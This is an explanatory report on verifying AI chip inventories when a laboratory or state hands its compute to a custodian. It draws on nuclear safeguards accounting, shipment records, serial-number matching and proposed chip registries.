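# Reconciling AI chip inventories when a state or lab hands over its compute

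## What is handed over and what has to be checked

Reconciling an AI chip inventory means checking a list of AI chips against purchase records and physical counts, then searching for chips that are not on the list. The task arises in a handover, when a state or an AI laboratory gives up control of its computing power, or compute, to another laboratory, a state or an international body. The custodian is the party that takes control, and the inspectorate is the body that checks the transfer. The inspectorate may belong to the custodian or to a third party. No one is known to have verified a handover of this kind. The literature is a small set of draft treaties and technical reports that draw on the older practice of nuclear inspection and arms control.

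Suppose a laboratory tells a new custodian that it has surrendered all its compute, 400,000 chips at nine sites, and submits a list of them, called the declaration. If inspectors visit the nine sites and count 400,000 chips of the right types, they have shown that the list is accurate, but they can't rule out more chips at a tenth site. They would also want to know who owns the building at site four, whether the list includes the 12,000 chips that the manufacturer shipped last month, and what happened to the older chips that the laboratory replaced a year ago.

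### Chips, clusters and the unit of account

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend chip. Manufacturers mount several chips, often eight, in a single computer called a server. Operators stack servers in a rack, a cabinet with its own power supply. Some newer products fill a whole rack, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips. A cluster is a group of servers or racks connected by a fast network so their chips can work together on one job.

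Chips of different generations differ several times over in speed, so a simple count is a poor measure of what a party holds. The usual remedy is to count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing another chip's score by 15,824 gives its value in H100-equivalents. The measure ignores memory, which also matters in training, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues judge speed to matter more.

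Suppose 300,000 of the laboratory's chips are H100s and 100,000 are a newer type, 2.5 times as fast. The declaration then covers 550,000 H100-equivalents. With 4,000 chips missing, the laboratory has kept back 0.7 percent of its capacity if they are all H100s and 1.8 percent if they are all the newer type. The inspectorate therefore needs to know the type of every missing chip as well as how many are missing.

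### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. The laboratory's list would be incorrect if site six held 38,000 chips instead of the 40,000 listed, and incomplete if the laboratory ran a tenth site and left it out.

Checking correctness is laborious but finite, because inspectors only have to visit the listed places and see whether the quantities match. Checking completeness is harder to bound, because unlisted chips could be anywhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the research organization RAND, separates the two tasks for AI agreements in general. States would have to verify that declared uses of compute follow the rules, and separately that no undeclared uses exist. The paper divides the second task into accounting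 for all the activity in known data centers and establishing that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. This division is a useful warning for a handover, because an undeclared cluster could be in a locked hall at one of the nine declared sites as well as in a secret building.

How much a failed search lowers the probability of a hidden site depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose the inspectorate initially thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a tenth site, and its search would find such a site half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. A search that would succeed nine times in ten would lower it to about 2 percent. Counting chips at the nine declared sites cannot reveal a tenth, so even a perfect count leaves the chance at roughly one in five. Honesty about the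 nine is only weak evidence of honesty in general, since a laboratory that meant to hide a site would take care to get the others right.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect declarations to bring most existing chips under control, leaving detection to find the rest. They conclude that detection is the first of the three tasks to become infeasible as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings, of which there are very many. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal and political obstacles, so it may understate the difficulty.

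### Which chips belong in the declaration

The parties must agree on what a declaration should contain before anyone can call it complete, starting with which kinds of processor to count. Koopmanschap and Barten count only AI accelerators, leaving out consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors. Scher and colleagues also include hardware that was not designed for AI but can be repurposed for it, and they concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips.

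The draft treaty obliges states to declare any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents that sit together or share a fast network. Two servers with eight H100s each stay within the limit, and a third exceeds it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule spares hobbyists. A treaty that binds whole societies needs a minimum like this. A laboratory that claims to be surrendering everything can reasonably list every chip it has, so it doesn't need one. A minimum would do harm there, because a thousand separate groups of 16 could leave 16,000 chips undeclared.

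Rented chips are harder to hand over than chips that the laboratory owns and runs in its own buildings, and they can make up much of a laboratory's compute. OpenAI has run much of its work in Microsoft's data centers, and Anthropic has long relied on Amazon and Google. A laboratory cannot surrender hardware that belongs to someone else. It can surrender only the rental contract and the accounts and passwords that give access to the machines, and it may not know the chips' serial numbers. This makes it likely that some chips will be declared twice, by both the laboratory and the cloud company, or not at all, because each leaves them to the other. The rules therefore have to assign every chip to one party. The custodian also has to make sure that the laboratory does not later rent more chips through a company with another name.

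Subsidiaries and foreign sites make it even harder to decide which chips the handover covers. A chip may be in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve a customer in a third. This is common enough that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Knowing who owns a chip does not establish who uses it or where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total.

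The declaration should include chips that are not in use, starting with orders the manufacturer has accepted but not delivered. If a laboratory has 60,000 chips due next month and declares only what is on site, changing the delivery address would be enough to create an undeclared cluster. Spare chips should also be declared, because they draw no electricity and appear on no network, yet a technician can install them in an afternoon. Retired chips raise the same concern, since some may be old but still work. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working chips until inspectors have overseen their destruction and a certificate is on file.

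### How a laboratory's handover differs from a state's

A laboratory has one management and may have one set of books. It hands over its compute partly by delivering hardware and partly by transferring contracts and access. The inspectorate can also check records held by the laboratory's suppliers, landlords, banks and cloud providers, which a government that supports the handover can compel them to produce.

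A state's handover covers chips held by many owners, including cloud companies, laboratories, universities, banks and the armed forces. The state has to find out what they hold before it can declare anything. It has strong tools for this. Scher and colleagues list several, including compulsory reporting, sales records from chip distributors, interviews with technicians who build data centers, and police investigation where someone seems to be concealing chips. But the party under inspection controls all of these tools, and Scher and colleagues admit that domestic collection may give too little assurance if a country sets out to undermine its own effort. State power is the inspectorate's best help when it inspects a laboratory, but when it inspects a state, it has to check how the state has used that power.

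For sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence sites, the draft treaty allows more reliance on instruments and less physical access for foreign inspectors. That may be the only arrangement military leaders would accept, but it makes the count weakest at the sites where a state would have most reason to understate how many chips it has.

A handover need not move any hardware. Under the same draft, large data centers stay in place and in private ownership, with inspectors present. Chips from small collections may be moved to larger sites, and their owners keep using them remotely. Owners keep title to the chips but give up control of them, or at least accept supervision.

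*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) comes closest to covering such transfers. It rates agreements under which states share AI chips as verifiable today, with political limits, and agreements to pool resources for a common goal as highly verifiable. The limits come from the sender's fear that the receiver will misuse the chips. In a handover, it is mainly the receiver who is suspicious, because the sender may have kept some chips. The favorable ratings therefore apply to the chips that arrive, but much less to the claim that there are no others.

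### The baseline date

Chip holdings change every week, so a declaration can be true only for a particular day, called the baseline date. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory onward, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. The baseline has to be accurate because this tracking won't find chips that were left out of it, and they may never be counted.

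The obvious way to cheat is to move chips before the baseline date. Suppose the invented laboratory opens talks in January and agrees to a baseline date of June 1. In March it sells 30,000 chips to a friendly company, on the private understanding that it can keep using them. On June 1 it declares the 400,000 that remain. Every entry on the list is correct, and on a narrow reading of the rules the list is also complete.

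Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would forbid states to split up, conceal or reassign chips to avoid declaring them. States would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to bring their clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. However, the prohibition would not bind states until the treaty entered into force, and negotiations may have lasted a year by then. Scher and colleagues also consider bringing in the largest data centers first and smaller ones later, which would suit a new inspectorate, but they acknowledge that the delay could give states more opportunity to hide chips.

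One answer is a look-back period: the declaration covers every sale, loan and shipment since some day well before the talks began, so that the March sale has to appear in it. Another is to put the baseline date itself in the past. Inspectors then have to work backward from a later count:

chips at the baseline date = chips counted today + departures since − arrivals since

If inspectors count 391,000 chips on August 30, and the records since June 1 list 14,000 departures and 5,000 arrivals, the stock on June 1 was 391,000 + 14,000 − 5,000 = 400,000, which matches the declaration. Nuclear inspectors balance plutonium accounts in much the same way. Even though the totals agree, someone still has to find the 14,000 chips that left. The earlier the declared date, the more the result depends on the declaring party's own records.

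### Where diplomacy stands

As of late November 2026, neither the US-China talks nor the voluntary accord between Washington and the AI companies requires any accounting of chips. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord on September 29. It includes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but its auditors have no chip inventory to check.

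In the same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was expected to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, human control over the technology, and a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

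When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with even that commitment. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on November 20, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The firmest measures that month were the Commerce Department's new restrictions, which limit China's access to advanced chips but do not establish how many it already has.

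## How nuclear inspectors balance an inventory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies the uranium and plutonium accounts of countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They start from the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a new count. Plutonium is harder to account for because much of it moves through a plant as liquid or powder, which no instrument can measure exactly. Chips are far easier to count, so some of the method applies to a handover almost unchanged, and other parts aren't needed.

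### One accounting period at a plant

The accounts need a boundary. A material balance area is a plant, or a section of one, where the operator can measure everything that crosses the boundary and can establish the stock inside when necessary. The material balance period runs from one full count to the next, usually a year. At the end of it, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

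MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

The part in parentheses is the book inventory, the amount that should be present according to the records. The closing inventory is the physical inventory, the amount the operator finds. Receipts include anything produced inside the area, and shipments include measured waste.

A hypothetical reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium. It receives another 8,000 kg in used fuel and ships 7,900 kg, so its books show 500 kg at the end of the year. The operator empties the equipment as far as possible, measures what is in the tanks and containers, and finds 470 kg. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 − 470 = 30 kg.

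Inspectors then check the operator's work by comparing the ledger with delivery receipts and weighing records, recalculating the book inventory from the last inventory they established, and measuring a selection of containers themselves. The 470 kg becomes next year's opening inventory, so mistakes carry over. If the operator overlooked 10 kg in a tank, this year's MUF is 10 kg too high, and next year's will be 10 kg too low once somebody finds it.

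Transfers between areas can produce a separate discrepancy, called the shipper-receiver difference. If the sender records 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg. These differences can accumulate for years. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) describes the reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan, which opened in 1977. By January 2003, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the senders had estimated was in the used fuel. The shortfall was nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium it had processed. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to discarded fuel casings, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman, a safeguards critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubts that anyone could know those amounts so precisely.

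### What inspectors are supposed to detect

The aim of the standard safeguards agreement is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Inspectors need numbers for "significant" and "timely" before they can plan inspections.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, allowing for losses in manufacture. For uranium it counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The figure is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, and 75 kg in uranium below that level, which needs further enrichment before use in a weapon.

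The timeliness goal sets how often inspectors must check that nobody has removed a significant quantity all at once. It depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The conversion times below come from the IAEA, and Lyman gives the goals as they stood in 2005. The IAEA could extend the goals in countries where it had concluded that there was no undeclared material or activity.

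| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

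Detection probability is the chance that inspectors will detect a diversion. When they check containers, it combines the chance of picking one that someone has tampered with and the chance that the measurement will reveal the shortfall. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the statistics will indicate missing material when nobody has diverted any. The IAEA generally keeps it low, for example at 1 percent, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm.

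### Why the accounts cannot find 8 kilograms

The invented plant's 30 kg is almost four significant quantities, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has taken plutonium. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and tend to cancel out. Systematic errors, such as those of a badly calibrated scale, push every reading the same way, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce them. Some plutonium, which inspectors call hold-up, also stays behind in pipes, filters and corners of the equipment, where the operator can only estimate it.

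Together these errors determine the standard error of MUF, which measures how far MUF typically is from the true value. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2 percent when a uranium enrichment plant closes its balance, 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25 percent at a store of nuclear waste. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1 percent is 80 kg.

To test whether a MUF is significant, inspectors begin by assuming that nothing is missing. In that case, MUF would land above or below zero by chance, and it would exceed 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg, one time in twenty. An alarm set at 132 kg therefore has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Now suppose someone removes exactly 132 kg. Measurement error is as likely to push MUF below the alarm level as above it, so the inspectors would catch the theft only half the time. To catch it 95 times in 100, they would need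 the loss to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, hardly more than the 5 percent chance at a plant where nothing was taken.

Lyman reports a similar figure for a real plant. In 1990, the critic Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated 246 kg for Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, assuming one full count a year. The agency once used this kind of figure as a practical goal, conceding that it could not meet the goal of 8 kg. It later dropped the relaxed standard. Some observers took that as a sign of stricter accounting, but Lyman suggests it could also have been a way to hide embarrassing results.

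Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms in order to catch more diversions, but this would help only a little. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the invented plant would have to lose about 318 kg before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing. Raising the rate to 20 percent would lower that amount to about 199 kg.

More frequent balances would help more. If errors shrank in line with throughput, a monthly balance could reveal a sudden loss of about 22 kg. But the operator can't empty a running plant every month, so the monthly figures depend partly on estimates of what is inside the equipment. A thief could also avoid detection by taking 2 kg at a time over a longer period.

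The Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain shows how far practice can fall short. In 2001 its operator and European inspectors said its system for closing balances almost continuously was fully operational. A pipe beside one of the tanks used for accounting later began to leak, and eventually spilled liquid containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. According to Lyman, nobody noticed the loss for eight months. The accounting staff found the first sign of it before the plant's safety instruments did, as several of those had failed. But nobody was trying to hide this loss, as a thief would.

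Hold-up caused a longer dispute at a plutonium fuel factory, also at Tokai. By 1994 the factory's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Measurements of the plutonium stuck inside the equipment had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, so even if all 69 kg was there, inspectors could not rule out with 95 percent confidence that someone had taken 8 kg. They asked the operator to cut open the equipment, and the operator refused until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. The cleanup and new equipment cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that MUF had fallen below 10 kg.

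### Seals and cameras

The IAEA supplements the accounts with containment and surveillance. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, though the seal can't prevent that. Simple seals are loops of wire with unique markings. Electronic seals can monitor a loop of fiber-optic cable and log every opening. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor doors, storage areas and transfer routes while the inspectors are away.

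If a seal is intact, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement instead of repeating it. Seals and cameras also make it harder for an operator to have the same material counted twice. An operator who has removed plutonium from one plant might otherwise borrow some from another during an inspection. A data-center owner could do the same with servers.

At a large reprocessing plant, inspectors therefore depend heavily on seals, cameras and their own presence to rule out losses smaller than a couple of hundred kilograms. These tools do not give them a second estimate of the plutonium in the pipes, and a broken seal or a gap in the video does not prove that any is missing. To find out, inspectors have to measure the material again, and that measurement is also subject to error.

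### Material to measure and items to count

All these difficulties concern bulk material, which the IAEA defines as liquids, gases, powders and large numbers of small units that are not individually identified, such as uranium fuel pellets. Once a factory loads the pellets into metal rods and bundles the rods into a numbered fuel assembly, the same uranium is in item form, and inspectors can count the assemblies and check their numbers. In an area that holds only items, MUF should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result.

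AI chips are items that inspectors can count. If the books show 40,000 chips at a site and a full count finds 39,992, either eight are missing or someone has made a mistake. The count has no standard error that could hide a theft, which is the biggest advantage chip inspectors have over nuclear inspectors. But this advantage depends on recorded serial numbers. Without them, chips in a warehouse are more like the pellets, because inspectors can compare the totals but cannot tell whether these are the same chips they saw last year.

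A discrepancy of zero does not prove that nothing has been taken. The IAEA warns that an operator can adjust MUF to any desired value through certain inventory changes, such as measured waste, if nobody verifies them. A laboratory could take 2,000 working chips out of a data center and record them as scrapped. The book inventory and the physical count would both fall by 2,000, so the removal would create no discrepancy.

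Inspectors of nuclear fuel look for dummy assemblies and for real ones with some of the material missing. Similar substitutions are possible with chips. A server case could be empty or hold six chips instead of eight, or a dead chip could replace a working one. A chip account has almost no measurement error, but inspectors still have to establish that each object matches its entry on the list and that each recorded departure took place.

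### Where chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium emits radiation that inspectors can measure through a closed container and that detectors at an exit can register. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth to collect particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across, which show what materials were once handled in a building. A chip in a box emits no such radiation, and it leaves no such trace in a room once it is removed. Inspectors can find chips from a distance only by the electricity and cooling they use while running, and a small cluster uses little of either.

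Chips are also small, valuable and easy to sell. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025 and fits in a suitcase. Finding plutonium in an unexpected place is alarming in itself because it has few lawful owners, but thousands of companies have good reasons to own AI chips. An inspector who finds undeclared chips in an office building therefore still has to show that they belonged in the declaration.

Obsolescence helps the inspectorate because hidden chips become less useful relative to newer ones. If a new generation is 2.5 times as fast, 10,000 hidden chips of the old type provide only as much computing power as 4,000 new ones, and the custodian's advantage grows as it buys newer hardware. Better software can make old chips more useful, however. By contrast with chips, plutonium stays usable for a long time, since plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, barely decays over a human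 lifetime.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compares nuclear and AI verification and is fairly optimistic overall. In both fields, inspectors have to check nationwide stocks of goods with peaceful and dangerous uses, protect secrets, and deal with well-resourced opponents. Governments have accepted heavy intrusion for nuclear agreements. Nearly all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements need not be harder than what governments have already managed.

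The preparations are substantial, though, and include secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data or software, and a modest inspection system already in operation that governments can strengthen later. Baker also envisions rules about how states train AI systems, enforced partly by mechanisms built into the chips. A custodian taking over existing hardware can't count on having such mechanisms. The nuclear precedent is evidence that states might let inspectors into their data centers, but weaker evidence that those inspectors could find chips kept elsewhere.

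### How many chips would matter

There is no agreed significant quantity for chips. The closest proposals are thresholds for reporting or monitoring a cluster, and they vary widely. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision.

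These thresholds determine which clusters a party has to report, while a significant quantity would determine how large a loss inspectors must be able to find. Nuclear agreements set the two separately: states have to account for plutonium in amounts far smaller than the significant quantity of 8 kg. The parties to a handover could likewise list every chip and separately define how much hidden compute would be dangerous.

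One way to find that figure is to start from what the hidden chips could do:

chips needed = operations in the training run ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds available)

Suppose the parties fear a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations in a year, so the run would take 8,000 H100s about a year, 32,000 about three months, and 16 about 500 years. Eight thousand H100s would be 2 percent of a declared stock of 400,000.

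The calculation also gives a timeliness goal, because the time the hidden chips need is the equivalent of the conversion time for plutonium. If 8,000 chips need a year, an annual search might come just in time, but if the laboratory could have hidden 32,000, inspectors would have to search at least every three months.

This figure is much less stable than the 8 kg for plutonium, which depends on physics and manufacturing losses. If training methods became ten times as efficient, 800 chips could do what 8,000 do now. Baker notes that limits on compute would ideally change with such improvements. The figure also depends on what the custodian fears, because a laboratory that has kept a copy of a finished model may need far fewer chips to run it than it needed to train it. The 16-chip limit leaves a wide margin for both problems but requires inspecting many more sites.

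### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. In Iraq, they checked declared nuclear material while the government pursued a weapons program largely at undeclared facilities. Balancing the declared material could not have revealed that program. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that this failure led governments to strengthen the system greatly. Reconstructing Iraq's weapons accounts was a later, separate task.

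Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type for states without nuclear weapons, the IAEA is supposed to cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it. The main obstacle to finding undeclared material had been inspectors' limited information and access, not the legal text. In 1993 the agency began a program to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States adopt the protocol in addition to their existing agreement.

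It requires them to report on much more than the material in their plants, including uranium mines, some kinds of nuclear waste, and exports of specialized equipment and materials such as heavy water. Inspectors also gain access to more places and can look for undeclared activity by taking environmental samples at a location they specify. They need prior approval from the agency's board of governors to sample across a wide area.

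An equivalent for chips would cover supporting equipment such as servers and cooling systems, undeclared buildings at declared sites, and short-notice access to undeclared sites. But nuclear inspectors can learn a lot from a short visit to a suspicious building by taking swabs, and chip inspectors would have no equivalent. If they arrive after the racks have been removed, they may find only power cables and cooling pipes, which many ordinary data centers also have.

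Baker finds no known major failure of nuclear safeguards where the Additional Protocol applies. This is encouraging, but few attempts to cheat are known, and an undiscovered violation would not appear in the record. In 2005 Lyman reported that the IAEA's head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol was not enough to ensure the discovery of every undeclared activity. The agency offers "credible assurances" and acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

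According to Baker, national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies, also volunteer tips about suspicious sites, and inspectors then investigate. A government that takes over a lab's chips could call on its own intelligence service, but a private custodian would have to persuade a government to share its intelligence.

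## Shipment records, serial numbers and chip registries

A chip leaves no physical trace in a room once it is removed, so inspectors depend on the records that companies make as it moves from factory to data center. Foundries use these records to bill for wafers, customs agencies use them to collect duty, and repair centers use them to check whether a warranty has expired. Nobody keeps them to track where every chip is, so inspectors have to piece that together themselves.

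### The trail of one chip

A foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan prints roughly 60 H100s on one silicon wafer and identifies the wafer by a lot number. A packaging plant mounts each working chip beside its memory. Manufacturers commonly store a permanent identifier inside the chip, which a buyer can read only with software. An assembler then fixes the chip to a circuit board with a printed serial number. Nvidia's management software can read the board's serial number and a separate electronic identifier on the company's data-center products. An inspector can compare the printed serial number with the one the software reads to see whether someone has changed the label.

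Most of the later records refer to the board, or to the server that contains it.

| Step | Identifier | Who holds the record | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafer lot number | Foundry, chip designer | How many chips the foundry made, and for whom |
| Packaging and testing | Identifier inside the chip | Packaging plant, chip designer | That a working chip existed |
| Circuit board | Printed serial number | Assembler, chip designer | That the chip was ready for sale, and who received it |
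| Server or rack | Server serial number, list of boards | Server builder | Which chips left the factory together |
| Distributor | Invoice number, sometimes serial numbers | Distributor, buyer, bank | A change of owner |
| Customs | Declaration number, product code, quantity | Customs agency, freight company | That a shipment with this description crossed a border |
| Data center | Asset tag, board serial number | Operator, sometimes a cloud customer | That the operator listed the chip at this site |
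| Repair | Old and new serial numbers | Chip maker or repair firm | That one board replaced another |
| Scrap | Certificate, sometimes serial numbers | Recycler | That the recycler claims to have destroyed the chip |

The early records are good evidence that a chip exists but weak evidence of where it is now. An invoice shows who bought a server, but the buyer may have put it anywhere. Customs records are of limited help because the agency that holds them relies largely on what the shipper wrote on the form. The form usually gives a product category, quantity and value but no serial numbers, and the category may also include ordinary servers.

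Companies along the supply chain can count different units. Nvidia's Blackwell chips contain two pieces of silicon, called dies, in a single package, so a foundry that counts dies will record two where the buyer records one chip.

### Matching the records

To check a declaration against this trail, inspectors could proceed as follows:

1. Collect records from several independent holders, and get them directly from each holder, since the laboratory could alter copies that passed through its hands.
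2. Put the identifiers into one format and join all records with the same board serial number.
3. Merge duplicates, such as a rented chip that both the laboratory and the cloud company declared.
4. Link each board to its server, so that an invoice or delivery note that names only the server also covers the boards inside.
5. Put each chip's records in date order and find its last recorded holder on the baseline date.
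6. Compare the result with the declaration in both directions.

The last step needs to compare the declaration and the records in both directions. Checking each declared chip against the records reveals chips that the laboratory listed but may not have, while checking each recorded chip against the declaration reveals chips that it may have but did not list.

Here is the result for six invented chips.

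| Board | Server | Last recorded holder | Declared by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | S-20 | Laboratory | Laboratory | Match |
| 1002 | S-20 until April | Chip maker's repair center | Laboratory | Listed, but no longer there |
| 1003 | S-20 since April | Laboratory | Nobody | Unlisted replacement for 1002 |
| 1004 | S-31 | Cloud company | Laboratory and cloud company | One chip, listed twice |
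| 1005 | S-44 | Leasing company | Nobody | Delivered to a warehouse that the laboratory rents |
| 1006 | S-12 | University | Laboratory | No record of a sale |

The declaration has five entries because 1004 appears twice. Suppose the leasing company turns out to be a front for the laboratory, and the university did sell it board 1006. The laboratory then had the use of five chips on the baseline date: 1001, 1003, 1004, 1005 and 1006. Both totals are five, so inspectors who compared only totals would miss that the declaration lists one chip twice, includes another that has gone and omits two that are there.

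Board 1005 is the most serious case and the hardest to find, because the chip maker's list contains millions of chips that belong to other customers, nearly all legitimately. Inspectors noticed 1005 only because they also had the delivery address and knew who rented the warehouse. They therefore need to search for shared addresses, directors and bank accounts as well as names.

Clerical errors will create many false leads. If one serial number in 200 is missing or mistyped, a declaration of 400,000 chips will produce about 2,000 flags even if no one cheated. Reading the numbers by machine would remove many of these errors, but old invoices and repair logs may exist only as scans or spreadsheets.

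Independent records help because a chip missing from one set may appear in another. If a distributor's records omit one chip in five and customs records omit one in ten, and the omissions are unrelated, only one chip in fifty will be missing from both. But a smuggler who avoids the distributor probably avoids customs too, so checking one set of records against the other is least reliable for smuggled chips, which are the ones inspectors most want to find.

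### Where the trail breaks

Resale is the simplest problem. A chip maker usually knows who first received a product but may never learn of later sales. Board 1006 could have had three owners since the university bought it, and one missing invoice would leave a gap in its ownership record. An inspector can still confirm that the chip exists by seeing it in the laboratory's rack. The greater risk is a chip that the laboratory recorded as sold but kept, because the recorded sale would explain its absence from the declaration.

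Repairs can put records out of step with the hardware even when everyone is honest. A technician may replace a failed board with a spare and update the asset list weeks later. Some repair shops can also remove a chip from a damaged board and solder it onto another, so the board's serial number no longer identifies the same chip. Inspectors then need the chip's electronic identifier and repair records that include it.

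People can also change labels or packaging deliberately. In a March 2026 case, the US Justice Department alleged that smugglers had shipped servers to China in unmarked boxes and used replicas to deceive inspectors (Exame, *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático*, 2026).

When a shell company buys chips, the invoice can be accurate without showing the real buyer. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found that restricted chips had reached China through shell companies and purchases for supposed research projects. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the group identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia processors moving along regional trade routes. At the H100's 2025 price of about $31,000, that would buy about 430 chips, whereas US authorities believe billions of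 dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers. C4ADS lacked the powers of an inspectorate, so its total is probably a poor guide to what investigators with subpoenas could find. Its findings suggest that outsiders can trace individual routes and still fall far short of a full account.

Much of the evidence of chip sales made before any registry existed may already be gone. US export regulations generally require companies to keep records for five years, so an exporter that sold chips in 2020 could lawfully have discarded the paperwork by now, although many companies keep it longer. For older chips, the inspectorate therefore has to rely more on finding the chips themselves.

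The matching procedure is weakest when one state has power over all the record holders. Huawei designs China's Ascend accelerators, and SMIC, a Chinese foundry, manufactures many of them. If Beijing wanted to hide a production run, it could tell the foundry, the packaging plant and the server builder to leave it out of their records. The companies' records could then match perfectly, but this would tell inspectors very little about whether chips were missing. A US handover would be easier to check in this respect, because TSMC holds records in Taiwan for many of Nvidia's chips. For Chinese accelerators, the best outside evidence is likely to come from foreign suppliers of manufacturing equipment and memory. Inspectors can use that evidence to help estimate total production, but not to recover the missing serial numbers.

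### Designs for a registry

A chip registry is a database of each chip's identifier, owner and location, which its operator updates at every transfer. With a good registry, inspectors could look up a chip's last holder instead of working it out from invoices. Proposals differ mainly in who would run the registry and what would happen to chips already sold.

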